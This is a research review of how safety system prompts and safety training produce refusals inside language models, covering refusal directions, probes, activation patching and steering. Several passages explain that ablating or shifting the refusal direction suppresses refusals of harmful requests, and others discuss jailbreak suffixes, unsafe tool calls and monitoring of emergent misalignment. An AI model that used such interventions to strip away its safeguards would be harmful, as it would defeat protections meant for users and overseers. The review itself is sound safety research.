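*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* applied most of these methods to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. It built 213 sets of four similar questions. The questions in one set ask how to find the phone number of a fictional character, a private individual, the Library of Congress and the management office of an apartment building. A model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two.

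The study used chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. It kept only question sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each reason for refusal, it subtracted the average activation on the answerable questions from the average on the matching refused ones.

The knowledge and safety shifts had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models at the layer where they agreed most. By the squared-cosine measure, 49 to 63 percent of one shift lay along the other. The study instead projected both shifts onto their bisector and reported lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 along it, with residuals of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures follow from the cosines, and even two unrelated shifts would have a length of 0.71 along their bisector.

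The shared part still looks substantial, though the study doesn't establish how high the cosine would be for edits unrelated to refusal. The study did check whether the questions' common templates could explain the similarity. The activations for the two kinds of answerable question were even more alike than those for the two kinds of refusal. If the templates alone explained the similarity, the opposite pattern would be expected. The permutation test randomly swaps the knowledge and safety labels within each set, which tends to make the two average shifts more alike, so it is suitable for testing whether the shifts differ but not whether they agree more than unrelated shifts would.

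Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. Cosine similarity can't show this difference because it is symmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63 percent on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The gap also appeared in two newer models, in models trained in the opposite order and in a separate set of 125 matched examples.

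According to the study, safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals rely more on a part of their own. A misplaced threshold could also explain some of this asymmetry. Safety refusals were also harder to identify, since probes trained and tested on them reached 82 to 86 percent, compared with 95 to 96 percent for knowledge refusals. That difference is too small to account for the whole asymmetry.

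The part specific to knowledge refusals emerged mainly in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" over "sure", while the difference between the two shifts separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The study concludes that models first determine whether to refuse and then specify why. It cautions that a residual is what remains geometrically and need not be a separate causal mechanism.

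Researchers could follow the same steps to compare safety prompts with safety training, but they would be comparing sources of refusal, whereas this study compared reasons for refusal. The shifts from prompts and training might differ in early layers and converge in later ones, the reverse of what this study found. Researchers would therefore need to compare the shifts at every layer, not only where they agree most.

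### Several directions with similar effects

Joad and colleagues found less similarity between the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, ranging from hate speech to incomplete questions. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy formed one cluster, and those for missing information and missing capabilities formed another.

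Even these moderate cosines may partly reflect how the researchers calculated the directions. For ten of the eleven, they subtracted an average drawn from the same pool of harmless prompts. If A, B and C are unrelated averages of equal size in a high-dimensional space, A − C and B − C have an expected cosine of 0.5 because both contain C.

The same problem affects prompt and training shifts. As defined earlier, the training shift adds the trained model's activation without a safety prompt, and the prompt shift subtracts it. Sampling error in that shared term pushes the cosine down, toward −0.5 if the activations differ only by independent errors of equal size. If researchers measure the prompt shift in the untrained model instead, both shifts subtract the same term, and the error pushes the cosine up, toward 0.5 under the same condition. Calculating the two shifts on different requests removes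 this bias.

Other evidence from Joad and colleagues supports a real shared part. Adding any of the directions usually produced similar, near-total refusal, though in Llama-3-8B the direction for incomplete questions raised refusal to only 65 percent on prompts that called for refusal. The directions differed more in the style of refusal. For example, those for hate speech and similar content produced moral judgements, while the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human.

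They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds. Refusal-related features alone could reconstruct the directions with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. Two directions that are half common core and half separate features would have a cosine of 0.5, so moderate cosines are compatible with a shared mechanism.

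Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found similar cross-effects in Qwen3-4B. They calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. Adding or subtracting one direction also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons. Directions calculated from question pairs that differed only in the relevant phrase had larger effects than those from separately collected question sets. The test questions were also matched pairs, which may have favoured the directions calculated from such pairs.

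A low cosine is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. Joad and colleagues and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) both cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who identified several independent refusal directions and multidimensional "concept cones". A cone contains every combination of its basis directions with weights of zero or more. If every direction in a cone leads to refusal, a safety prompt and safety training could move activations along two perpendicular directions in it and still both cause refusal.

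Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Later layers are nonlinear, so a change along one direction can alter the effect of a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues' representational independence is a stricter criterion than geometry alone, since it requires two directions to remain independent when researchers intervene on one of them.

### Refusals that come from an instruction

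Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing a safety prompt with safety training. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they tried to find the smallest number of directions that can control refusal, which they call its steering dimensionality. They calculated directions from harmful and harmless prompts, then ablated one, two, three or five of them while the models answered 50 requests in each of four situations.

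Intervening on one direction was enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests, whether or not a safety prompt told the models to decline them. If the prompt had been able to cause refusal by itself through a separate mechanism, more refusals should have survived when it was present. This result favours a shared direction, although the prompt may have been too weak to cause many refusals without safety training.

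When the instruction was to refuse every request, ablating the same directions had little effect. This was true for both harmful and harmless requests, so the type of request can't explain the difference. An instruction can evidently make a model refuse without much use of the direction that safety training relies on. An ordinary safety prompt is more like the first instruction, because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to follow it, which isn't necessary when the instruction is to refuse everything.

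Wang and colleagues also looked for directions behind this more general kind of refusal by comparing refusing and cooperative answers to the same harmless question. Even five directions did not control it reliably. Ablating them had little effect on refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it made the answers less coherent. They conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than refusal due to safety training. Alternatively, directions taken from finished answers may not match what happens before the model starts to write very well. By default, they ablated directions only in the middle third of the layers, so refusal might also have depended on computation in other layers.

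### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference between these instructions suggests that a safety prompt and safety training might share one step of refusal but not another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction for recognising a request as harmful and another for the tendency to refuse it. Joad and colleagues cite similar work by Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out refusal.

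Suppose the refusal projection just before the answer equals the harmfulness projection at the end of the request plus any direct push toward refusal. A disguised harmful request starts with a harmfulness projection of 1, so its refusal projection is also 1. Training the model to recognise the disguise raises the harmfulness projection to 4, which raises the refusal projection by 3. A safety prompt leaves the harmfulness projection at 1 but adds a direct push of 2 to the refusal projection. Just before the answer, both shifts point along the refusal direction and could have a cosine close to 1. At the end of the request, only training has moved the activation along the harmfulness direction.

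This would give a developer a partial backup. If a new disguise hides the harm from the trained model, its harmfulness projection falls back to 1, but the prompt still raises the refusal projection to 3. If something blocks the effect of the refusal projection on the answer, neither safeguard works. The prompt would also raise the refusal projection by 2 on harmless requests.

Existing results are compatible with this arrangement but don't establish it. The safety prompts that Zheng and colleagues tested mainly affected readiness to refuse, while the jailbreak training that Pan and colleagues studied also changed how a middle layer responded to harmful subject matter. However, the two studies used different models and methods. The system prompt also comes before the request, so it could affect the harmfulness judgement through attention as well.

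A useful comparison would therefore report at least two cosines between the shifts, one at the end of the request and another just before the answer. A high cosine at the second position alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason that the top-layer movement Zheng and colleagues measured is weak evidence.

### Persona vectors

Researchers have already measured the effects of prompts and training on a common axis for traits other than refusal. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy by comparing a model's activations under system prompts that encourage each trait with its activations under prompts that discourage it. They found that how far fine-tuning moved the model along a trait's vector correlated strongly with changes in that trait.

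Such a correlation supports a shared axis, but it doesn't imply a high cosine between the two shifts. Training can move a model along a persona vector in proportion to the trait even if most of the training shift is in other directions. The vector also comes from prompts, so movement along it under similar prompts is partly expected. Movement along it after training is more informative, because training wasn't used to define the vector.

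Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a similar approach with a harmlessness axis, which is close to refusal. They made it by contrasting system prompts that described a safe, responsible AI with prompts that removed safety constraints. They also made six axes for other traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. They took all seven from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed, so they could measure every later checkpoint against the same directions.

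They then fine-tuned four chat models on data that included insecure code and bad medical advice. Training on such data can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the training. One combination of the seven axes accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in how the models moved. Movement along it was mostly toward less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The fine-tuning therefore moved activations away from the state that safety prompts produce, as would be expected if prompts and training share an axis.

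However, harmless training produced much of the same movement. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on school mathematics moved activations in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far. The researchers also trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible answers moved activations 72 percent as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65 percent as far in Qwen. But across all four models, at most 0.46 percent of responses were misaligned after training on sensible answers, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after training on dangerous ones.

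All seven axes together were more informative than any single measure tested. A monitor based on all seven missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7 percent and raised false alarms on 25.5 percent. If refusal is similar, comparing movement along only one safety-related axis could easily overstate what a safety prompt and safety training have in common.

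Hunter and colleagues compared how prompting and training change behaviour. They used each method to strengthen one trait at a time and measured the side effects on 23 others. The side effects of system prompts and of supervised fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.58. But the average side effects of fine-tuning runs that targeted other traits predicted those of a given run with the same correlation, 0.58, so some of the similarity between the two methods may reflect changes that occur whichever trait is targeted.

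Their results also suggest that findings about personality traits may not apply to refusal. One of the 24 traits was willingness to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 50 examples increased it in all three models tested, but a system prompt asking for it did not increase it in either of the two chat models. It was the only trait that system prompts failed to strengthen. A prompt that supports existing safety training might have a different effect from one that opposes it, so the effect of safety prompts on refusal needs separate measurements.

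## Interventions that test whether a shift causes the refusal

A safety prompt and safety training can shift activations in the same direction and still cause refusal in different ways. Suppose each shifts the activation just before the answer by 2 along the refusal direction, but the prompt also changes something at an earlier token that makes the model refuse regardless of this shift. The two measured shifts have a cosine similarity of 1, but undoing the prompt's shift would not stop the refusals the prompt causes.

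A low cosine can also mislead, because vectors that point in different directions may still act through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors whose cosines with one another were only 0.10 to 0.42. One was the usual difference between means. They trained the other two on example answers, one to make the examples more likely and the other to favour one kind of answer over its opposite. For each vector, they searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B for the connections between components that carry its effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85 percent of the effect of the difference between means. The connections identified for one vector also worked well for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

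All three vectors were applied at the same layer, so this result covers only what the model does after it. The shifts from a safety prompt and safety training could likewise have low cosine similarity at one layer and still act through the same later components. To find out what causes the refusals, researchers have to change the projection directly and see whether refusal changes.

### Imposing and removing the shift

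In the broadest version of the test, researchers run the model with the safety prompt, save the activations at one layer, and copy them into a run on the same request without the prompt. If the model now refuses, the copied activations are enough to cause refusal. But they include all of the prompt's effects at that layer, including any on tone or format, so this version can't show whether the refusal direction is responsible.

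Copying only the projection is a narrower test. With x as an activation in the run without the prompt,

x′ = x + (projection with prompt − projection without prompt)u

Researchers can add the safety prompt's shift to a request without the prompt, using either that request's own shift or the average over all requests. They can also keep the prompt and remove its shift. Having the prompt or not, and the shift or not, gives four conditions, shown here with invented log-odds of refusal.

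| | Projection as without the prompt | Projection as with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt absent | −1 | 1 |
| Prompt present | 0 | 2 |

The prompt raises the log-odds from −1 to 2. Imposing its shift without the prompt raises them by 2, and removing the shift under the prompt lowers them by 2. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the two unpatched runs:

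share = (patched score − original score) / (score in the other run − original score)

Imposing the shift tests whether it can cause refusal by itself, and removing it tests whether the prompt's effect depends on it. The refusal score is the difference between the model's scores for the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token. In the example, the shift accounts for two thirds of the prompt's effect on this score in both tests, so the prompt must cause the other third in some other way.

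Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers, so researchers repeat each test with a random change of the same size. Suppose an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has length 64 and a projection of 20 on the refusal direction. Its projection on a random direction is typically about 1, because activations in this model have 4,096 entries. Ablating the refusal direction therefore moves the activation by 20, while ablating a random direction moves it by about 1, which is too little for a useful control. Adding a random shift of length 20 would be a fairer comparison.

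Random directions also differ in their effects, so it helps to try many. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tests individual neurons instead of directions and compares each candidate with a set of 300 control neurons.

### Extra tokens in the prompted run

A safety prompt makes the input longer, which complicates patching. If a 50-token prompt comes before the request, the fifth token of the request is at position 5 in one run and position 55 in the other. Researchers can match each request token to the same token in the other run, or count back from the end of the input, but the prompt's tokens have no counterpart in the shorter run. Adding a neutral prompt of the same length to the shorter run would keep the positions equal.

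Even when the two tests edit matching positions, the prompt can still affect the answer by other routes. If researchers remove the shift from the request's tokens at layer 15, attention at layer 16 can still read the prompt and rebuild the shift, and every token of the answer can attend to the prompt too. These routes are absent when researchers impose the shift in a run without the prompt, so the two tests differ in more than the projection. Repeating the removal at every later layer would stop the model from rebuilding the shift, but it could also suppress unrelated movement along the same direction. Blocking attention to the prompt after layer 15 would also separate the routes.

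The words a model has already generated can also sustain an intervention's effect. In one example from *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) changed only the activation at the last input token of OLMo 3 7B. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further intervention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that forcing the opening words, without changing the activations, had the same outcome as adding a refusal direction. The paper concludes that the direction selects the first token and that ordinary text generation produces the rest of the response.

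An intervention close to the output may therefore determine only the first word of the response. Earlier layers are more informative for interventions, as they are for measurements.

### A clinician protocol that reduces refusal

*Risk and Refusal* comes closest to running this test on a prompt, although its prompt reduces refusal. Refusing to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts can harm them, so the prompt, a protocol written with clinicians, tells a model how to acknowledge distress, check on the person's safety and connect them with human help. The researchers ran causal tests on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two open models that refused such disclosures most often.

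The refusal direction came from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. In both models, ablating this direction almost eliminated explicit refusals of the disclosures. These refusals therefore depended on a direction that the models also use to refuse harmful requests.

The guidance lowered the average projection by 5.7 to 7.7 in Phi and by 1.0 to 1.4 in Llama, depending on the dataset. The researchers subtracted this amount when the guidance was absent and added it back when the guidance was present. They did the same with random shifts of equal size.

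They ran these tests on every disclosure that the model had originally refused and, where possible, an equal number that it had answered. A model may refuse a post on one run and answer it on the next, so they also generated new responses without any intervention. The table gives the percentage of responses that were refusals, which include explicit refusals, responses that only direct the person elsewhere, and generic sympathy that ignores what the person wrote. The rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary sample of posts.

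| Model and posts | No guidance | Shift imposed | Random shift imposed | Guidance | Shift reversed under guidance | Random shift under guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, Reddit | 35.3 | 15.2 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Phi, SH-Detection | 37.4 | 16.3 | 38.7 | 18.5 | 47.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi, X-Sensitive | 39.9 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama, Reddit | 34.0 | 14.9 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
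| Llama, SH-Detection | 29.6 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama, X-Sensitive | 39.1 | 23.9 | 30.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

On the Reddit posts, imposing the shift in Phi cut refusal from 35.3 to 15.2 percent, and reversing it under guidance raised refusal from 1.7 to 10.5 percent. Both effects were predicted, and random shifts produced neither. The protocol therefore seems to reduce refusal partly by lowering the projection on the refusal direction.

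On the other two datasets, reversing the shift raised refusal in Phi above its level without guidance. The guidance may also increase refusal in some other way, which becomes visible once the shift is gone. Or the intervention may have been stronger than the natural shift. The researchers measured the shift at the last input token but applied the reversal at every token position, and the guidance may have changed the projection less at the other positions.

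The result also depended somewhat on the layer. The main test in Phi used layer 16, which the researchers chose partly because it predicted refusals of the disclosures. They repeated the test on the Reddit posts at layer 21, which they chose using only general requests. Imposing the shift there cut refusal to 18.7 percent, but a random shift cut it to 24.0 percent, so only part of the effect was specific to the refusal direction. Reversing the shift under guidance raised refusal to 8.2 percent, compared with 2.0 percent with a random shift.

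### The weaker result in Llama

The paper describes the effects of random shifts in Llama as comparable to those of the measured shift, which holds for explicit refusals but not for all refusals combined. Explicit refusals of the Reddit posts fell from 18.6 to 6.2 percent with the measured shift and to 7.7 percent with a random one. All refusals combined fell from 34.0 to 14.9 percent with the measured shift, but only to 31.7 percent with a random one.

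Counting only phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals would make these interventions look more effective than they were. Ablating the direction in Phi reduced explicit refusals of the Reddit posts from 19.7 to 0.5 percent, but refusals of any kind fell only from 35.3 to 18.6 percent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated a component of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B. For one set of prompts, formal refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent of outputs, while responses that deflected the request rose from 35 to 50 percent.

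Reversing the shift under guidance restored no refusals in Llama, and a floor effect could explain some of this. Guidance had already reduced refusal of the Reddit posts to 0.5 percent, or about 2 of 388. If the readout is linear, reversing the shift should change the log-odds of refusal by the same amount with and without guidance. That predicts only about 6 refusals of the Reddit posts, which is hard to distinguish from 2. Over all three datasets, however, the same calculation predicts about 22 refusals, whereas guidance alone gave 10 and reversing the shift under guidance gave about 5, so a floor effect seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

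Larger additions did bring refusals back. The researchers added 0.75 times the full difference between the harmful and harmless means to Llama under guidance, using 200 posts from each dataset. Refusal rose to between 23 and 70 percent, compared with at most 1.5 percent for random shifts of the same size. The refusal direction could therefore still cause refusals under guidance, but guidance had evidently moved the model further from refusing than the measured shift can account for.

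Lowering the projection on the refusal direction made the model more willing to respond, but the protocol also improved the content of the responses, and it must have done that in some other way. Another model checked each response for 29 possible faults, such as missing signs of danger or giving inaccurate information, without knowing which prompt had produced it. On the Reddit posts, 44.7 percent of Phi's responses had at least one fault without guidance, compared with 2.9 percent with it. When the researchers reversed the shift under guidance, the model refused more often, but only 3.7 percent of its responses had a fault. Imposing the shift without guidance raised the share from 44.7 to 57.4 percent.

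### Prompts that increase refusal

A prompt can add refusals in more ways than it can prevent them. Refusals of the disclosures depended on the refusal direction, so a prompt that prevents them has to lower the projection onto that direction or interfere with the computation that follows. A prompt that adds refusals could raise the projection, or it could cause refusals through a route that hardly involves this direction, as seems to happen when an instruction tells a model to refuse every request.

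The study shows that instructions change Phi's behaviour partly by shifting its activations along the refusal direction. It would therefore not be surprising if a safety prompt raised refusal through the same direction. A test of this would need requests that the model often answers without the prompt, so that refusal has room to rise.

Both models already had safety training, and the researchers did not vary it. If a safety prompt passed the same test, we would know that it acts through a direction the trained model uses to refuse. We would still need to test a version of the model without safety training to learn whether the training moved requests along that direction or changed the readout.

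### A related test with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, applied a similar test to another change in context. They gave five models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the model could call tools, for example to send money or retrieve a patient's records. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call.

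In four of the five models, the tool setting lowered the projection on the refusal direction. A lower projection also predicted unsafe calls in every model. In a random pair of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the lower projection 76 to 86 percent of the time. But restoring each projection to its value in chat prevented only 13 to 90 percent of unsafe calls, and less than half in most models, so the lower projection was only a partial cause of them. After this change, the models mostly stopped calling tools instead of making safer calls.

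The choice of refusal direction may partly explain the result. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, rather than the layer where the direction most affected refusal. In Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B, ablating the direction increased refusal of harmful chat requests, whereas ablating a direction that causes refusal should reduce it. Restoring the projection in those models is therefore a poor test of whether refusal in general carries over to tool use.

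The benchmark also includes a system prompt with explicit safety reminders. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma and from 37 to 11 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 25 to 23 percent in Mistral-7B. Copying projections between runs with these two system prompts would test a safety prompt more directly than copying them between chat and tool settings.

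### When imposing and removing disagree

In the invented example, imposing and removing the shift gave the same share of the prompt's effect. In a real model they may not. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two tests measure different quantities. A mediator is an internal state that passes on part of a cause's effect, and what it passes on can depend on the rest of the model. With the shift along the refusal direction as the mediator, the two tests differ by

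interaction = (prompt − prompt with shift removed) − (shift imposed − neither)

Suppose a prompt causes refusal through two routes, one of which is the shift. If either route is enough, imposing the shift makes the model refuse, but removing it while the prompt is present changes nothing because the other route still works. If both routes are necessary, imposing the shift alone does nothing, and removing it stops the refusals. Running only one of these tests would therefore give a misleading answer in one of the cases. The interaction between a safety prompt and safety training has the same form.

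Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on choosing the right one of two names, and measured how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one. Copying one attention head's output from an ordinary run into a run on an altered prompt increased this difference by 2.58, but replacing the same head's output in the ordinary run reduced it by only 0.29. A researcher who only removed components would have greatly underestimated this head's importance.

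Other components can also take over after an ablation. In the same model, another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the researchers ablated the main heads that supply the name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several examples of such self-repair, some of which come from the normalisation of activations between layers. If safety training gave a model a backup route to refusal, removing a safety prompt's shift might have little effect even though the prompt normally uses the refusal direction. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats its tests for safety neurons after the first round to find such backups.

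The interaction tends to grow with the difference between the two runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that its size depends on how far the mediator moves, how far the rest of the model's state moves, and how nonlinearly the later computation combines the two changes, so it is zero if that computation is linear. When the prompts differed by a single word that made a noun singular or plural, the two tests ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With more dissimilar prompts in the name task, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in a larger version of GPT-2 it was 0.15.

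Adding a whole safety prompt is a large change, so sizeable interactions are likely. Comparing the safety prompt with one that differs in only a few words, such as the instruction to refuse, would probably reduce them. A smaller intervention, such as an average prompt shift instead of ablation, also helps.

For Phi on the Reddit posts, the two tests disagree in a way that is hard to interpret. Guidance lowered the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points. Imposing the shift accounts for 60 percent of this drop, and reversing it under guidance accounts for 26 percent. On the log-odds scale, calculated from the overall rates, the shares are 32 and 55 percent. Because the choice of scale changes which test gives the larger share, the results show only that the shift accounts for a substantial part of the effect but not all of it.

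### From harm detection to refusal

If the refusal direction reflects a decision that depends on earlier recognition of harm, researchers can also test the link between that recognition and the decision. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tested this link in six chat models in *From Detection to Refusal*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a word made the request harmful, such as "bomb" versus "model". Both prompts in a pair were the same length, which avoids mismatched positions.

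They identified harm-detection heads as the attention heads that attended more to the critical word when it was harmful. Refusal heads were those whose output pointed most strongly along a refusal direction while the model wrote its answer. They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless runs, and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution the swap explained.

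| Model | Harmless output patched into harmful run | Harmful output patched into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five models, the refusal heads clearly responded to the detection heads in both directions. Everything before the detection heads stayed the same, so Chu and colleagues could rule out that both groups were responding to a common earlier cause. LLaMA-3 was an exception, perhaps because its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse.

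In every model, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it, a pattern that Vaidvanathan and colleagues associate with backup components. When the request is harmful, other parts of the model can probably still supply this signal to the refusal heads after the detection heads lose it. The patching experiments measured the refusal heads' contribution, not the refusal rate, so they do not show how many refusals depended on this route.

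Chu and colleagues also multiplied the weights of these components by fixed factors, using whichever combination worked best in each model. Under attacks that add optimised text to a request, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.2 to 69.7 percent. Refusal of harmless but risky-looking requests also rose in five of the six models. Changing these weights can therefore make models safer, but ordinary safety training may work differently.

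The same kind of patching could show where a safety prompt acts. Researchers could add the prompt while holding the detection heads' output at the value it has without the prompt. If the refusal heads still contributed more than they do without the prompt, the prompt would have to act at a later stage or reach the refusal heads by another route. That would fit the evidence that safety prompts mostly make models more ready to refuse. The same test on a model before and after safety training would show whether training acts at the same stage as the prompt.

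### Reasoning text as a second carrier of refusal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can keep a model refusing even when the activations that first produced it are changed. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using harmful requests that the model normally refused. When they intervened on the refusal direction but kept the model's original reasoning, most refusals remained. When they let the model write new reasoning during the intervention, nearly all refusals disappeared. When they then stopped the intervention but kept the new reasoning, about half of the effect persisted.

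In models that reason before answering, the reasoning is therefore worth testing as well as the shift at the end of the request. A safety prompt could change the activations there, and those activations could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Removing the shift after the model has written its reasoning might have little effect, even if the shift started the process. To separate these steps, researchers could copy reasoning written under a safety prompt into a run without the prompt. They could also intervene on the projection, both with that reasoning fixed and with the model free to rewrite it.

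Yang and colleagues tested only one model. They noticed that the original reasoning tended to include ethical justifications for refusing, but they did not test whether those passages caused the refusals. A safety prompt and safety training might lead to similar ethical statements in the reasoning. Both could then cause refusals through that text, even if they produced different shifts at the end of the request.

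### Steering vectors that reproduce a prompt

Zhu and Zhu prove a theorem that limits what researchers can conclude from finding a vector that, when added to activations, has the same effect as the safety prompt. Such a match is much weaker evidence than it seems that prompting and training share a mechanism.

An attention head outputs a weighted average. Each earlier token has a value, the information it contributes, and a weight, which determines how much that value counts. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum, with a combined weight of 4. If the prompt token is absent but a vector changes the request token's weight to 4 and its value to 5, the contribution is still 20 and the combined weight is still 4, so the head's output is the same.

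Zhu and Zhu show that a suitable vector exists as long as some change to a token's activation can alter its weight without altering its value. A similar vector exists for a prompt of several tokens. The proof covers attention at a single layer with all other activations held fixed. The vector depends on the prompt and input, and the match can get worse as the input changes. In OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to increase with prompt length. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

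The theorem does not depend on what the prompt means. Under the same conditions, a vector could reproduce the attention effect of a prompt about cooking, so the fact that a vector can do this for a safety prompt is no evidence of a connection with safety training. The proof that weight updates can reproduce a prompt has the same limitation. Researchers who look for a vector that fits may find one only because they had enough freedom in choosing it.

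A better test uses a vector chosen independently of the prompt's effect, such as a refusal direction from ordinary requests or the training shift. *Risk and Refusal* chose its direction this way but took the size of the shift from the prompt. Zhu and Zhu report that their constructed vectors correlated highly with ordinary differences between means. The theorem does not require this correlation, which makes it more interesting evidence of a link between prompting and steering than the theorem itself. Constructing vectors for unrelated prompts of the same length would show how much of the correlation is specific to the behaviour.

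## What happens to refusal rates when prompt and training are stacked

Few researchers have intervened on the effects of a safety prompt and safety training in the same model, but several have added a safety prompt to a safety-trained model and counted refusals. The counts show how many more harmful requests the model refuses with both safeguards, and how many more harmless ones. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the same internal change can raise refusal rates by very different amounts.

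### Effects hidden by a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues give the clearest example of a ceiling effect. Llama-2-chat, which had undergone extensive safety training, complied with none of their 100 harmful questions, with or without a safety prompt. Because compliance was already zero without a prompt, adding one could not reduce it further. The prompts still affected the model, raising its refusal rate on 100 harmless questions from 4 percent to 10, 11 or 21 percent, depending on the prompt.

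The table gives the percentages for all eight models with the official Llama 2 safety prompt.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, no prompt | Harmful questions answered, prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | Harmless questions refused, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
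| Mistral v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama had explicitly undergone extensive safety training. In these two, the prompt raised refusal of harmless questions by 17 and 14 points, compared with 1 to 7 points in the others. This gap could come entirely from the other models' lower starting rates, rather than from training making a model more sensitive to the prompt. On the log-odds scale, Vicuna's rise from 1 to 8 percent is 2.2, while Llama-2-chat's rise from 4 to 21 percent is 1.9. The models also differ in much besides safety training, so comparing them is a poor substitute for testing one model before and after safety training.

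Of the two heavily trained models, only CodeLlama could still refuse more harmful questions. Its refusal rate rose from 96 to 99 percent on harmful questions and from 6 to 20 percent on harmless ones, and both changes are about 1.4 in log-odds. This would fit a prompt that pushes every request toward refusal by the same amount, although the increase on harmful questions depends on only three of them.

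### Four conditions in LLaVA-1.5

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, measured refusal with a safety prompt alone, with safety training alone, with both and with neither. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images.

Long and colleagues also sorted defences by their effect on refusal. They asked the 13B model whether it would comply with each request or refuse it, and took the probability of each answer from the model's token scores. Safety prompts and fine-tuning both raised the average probability of refusal on harmful and benign requests, but did not necessarily widen the gap between the two groups, an effect they call a "safety shift". Rewriting the request, for example by first having the model describe the image, tended to widen the gap, which they call "harmfulness discrimination".

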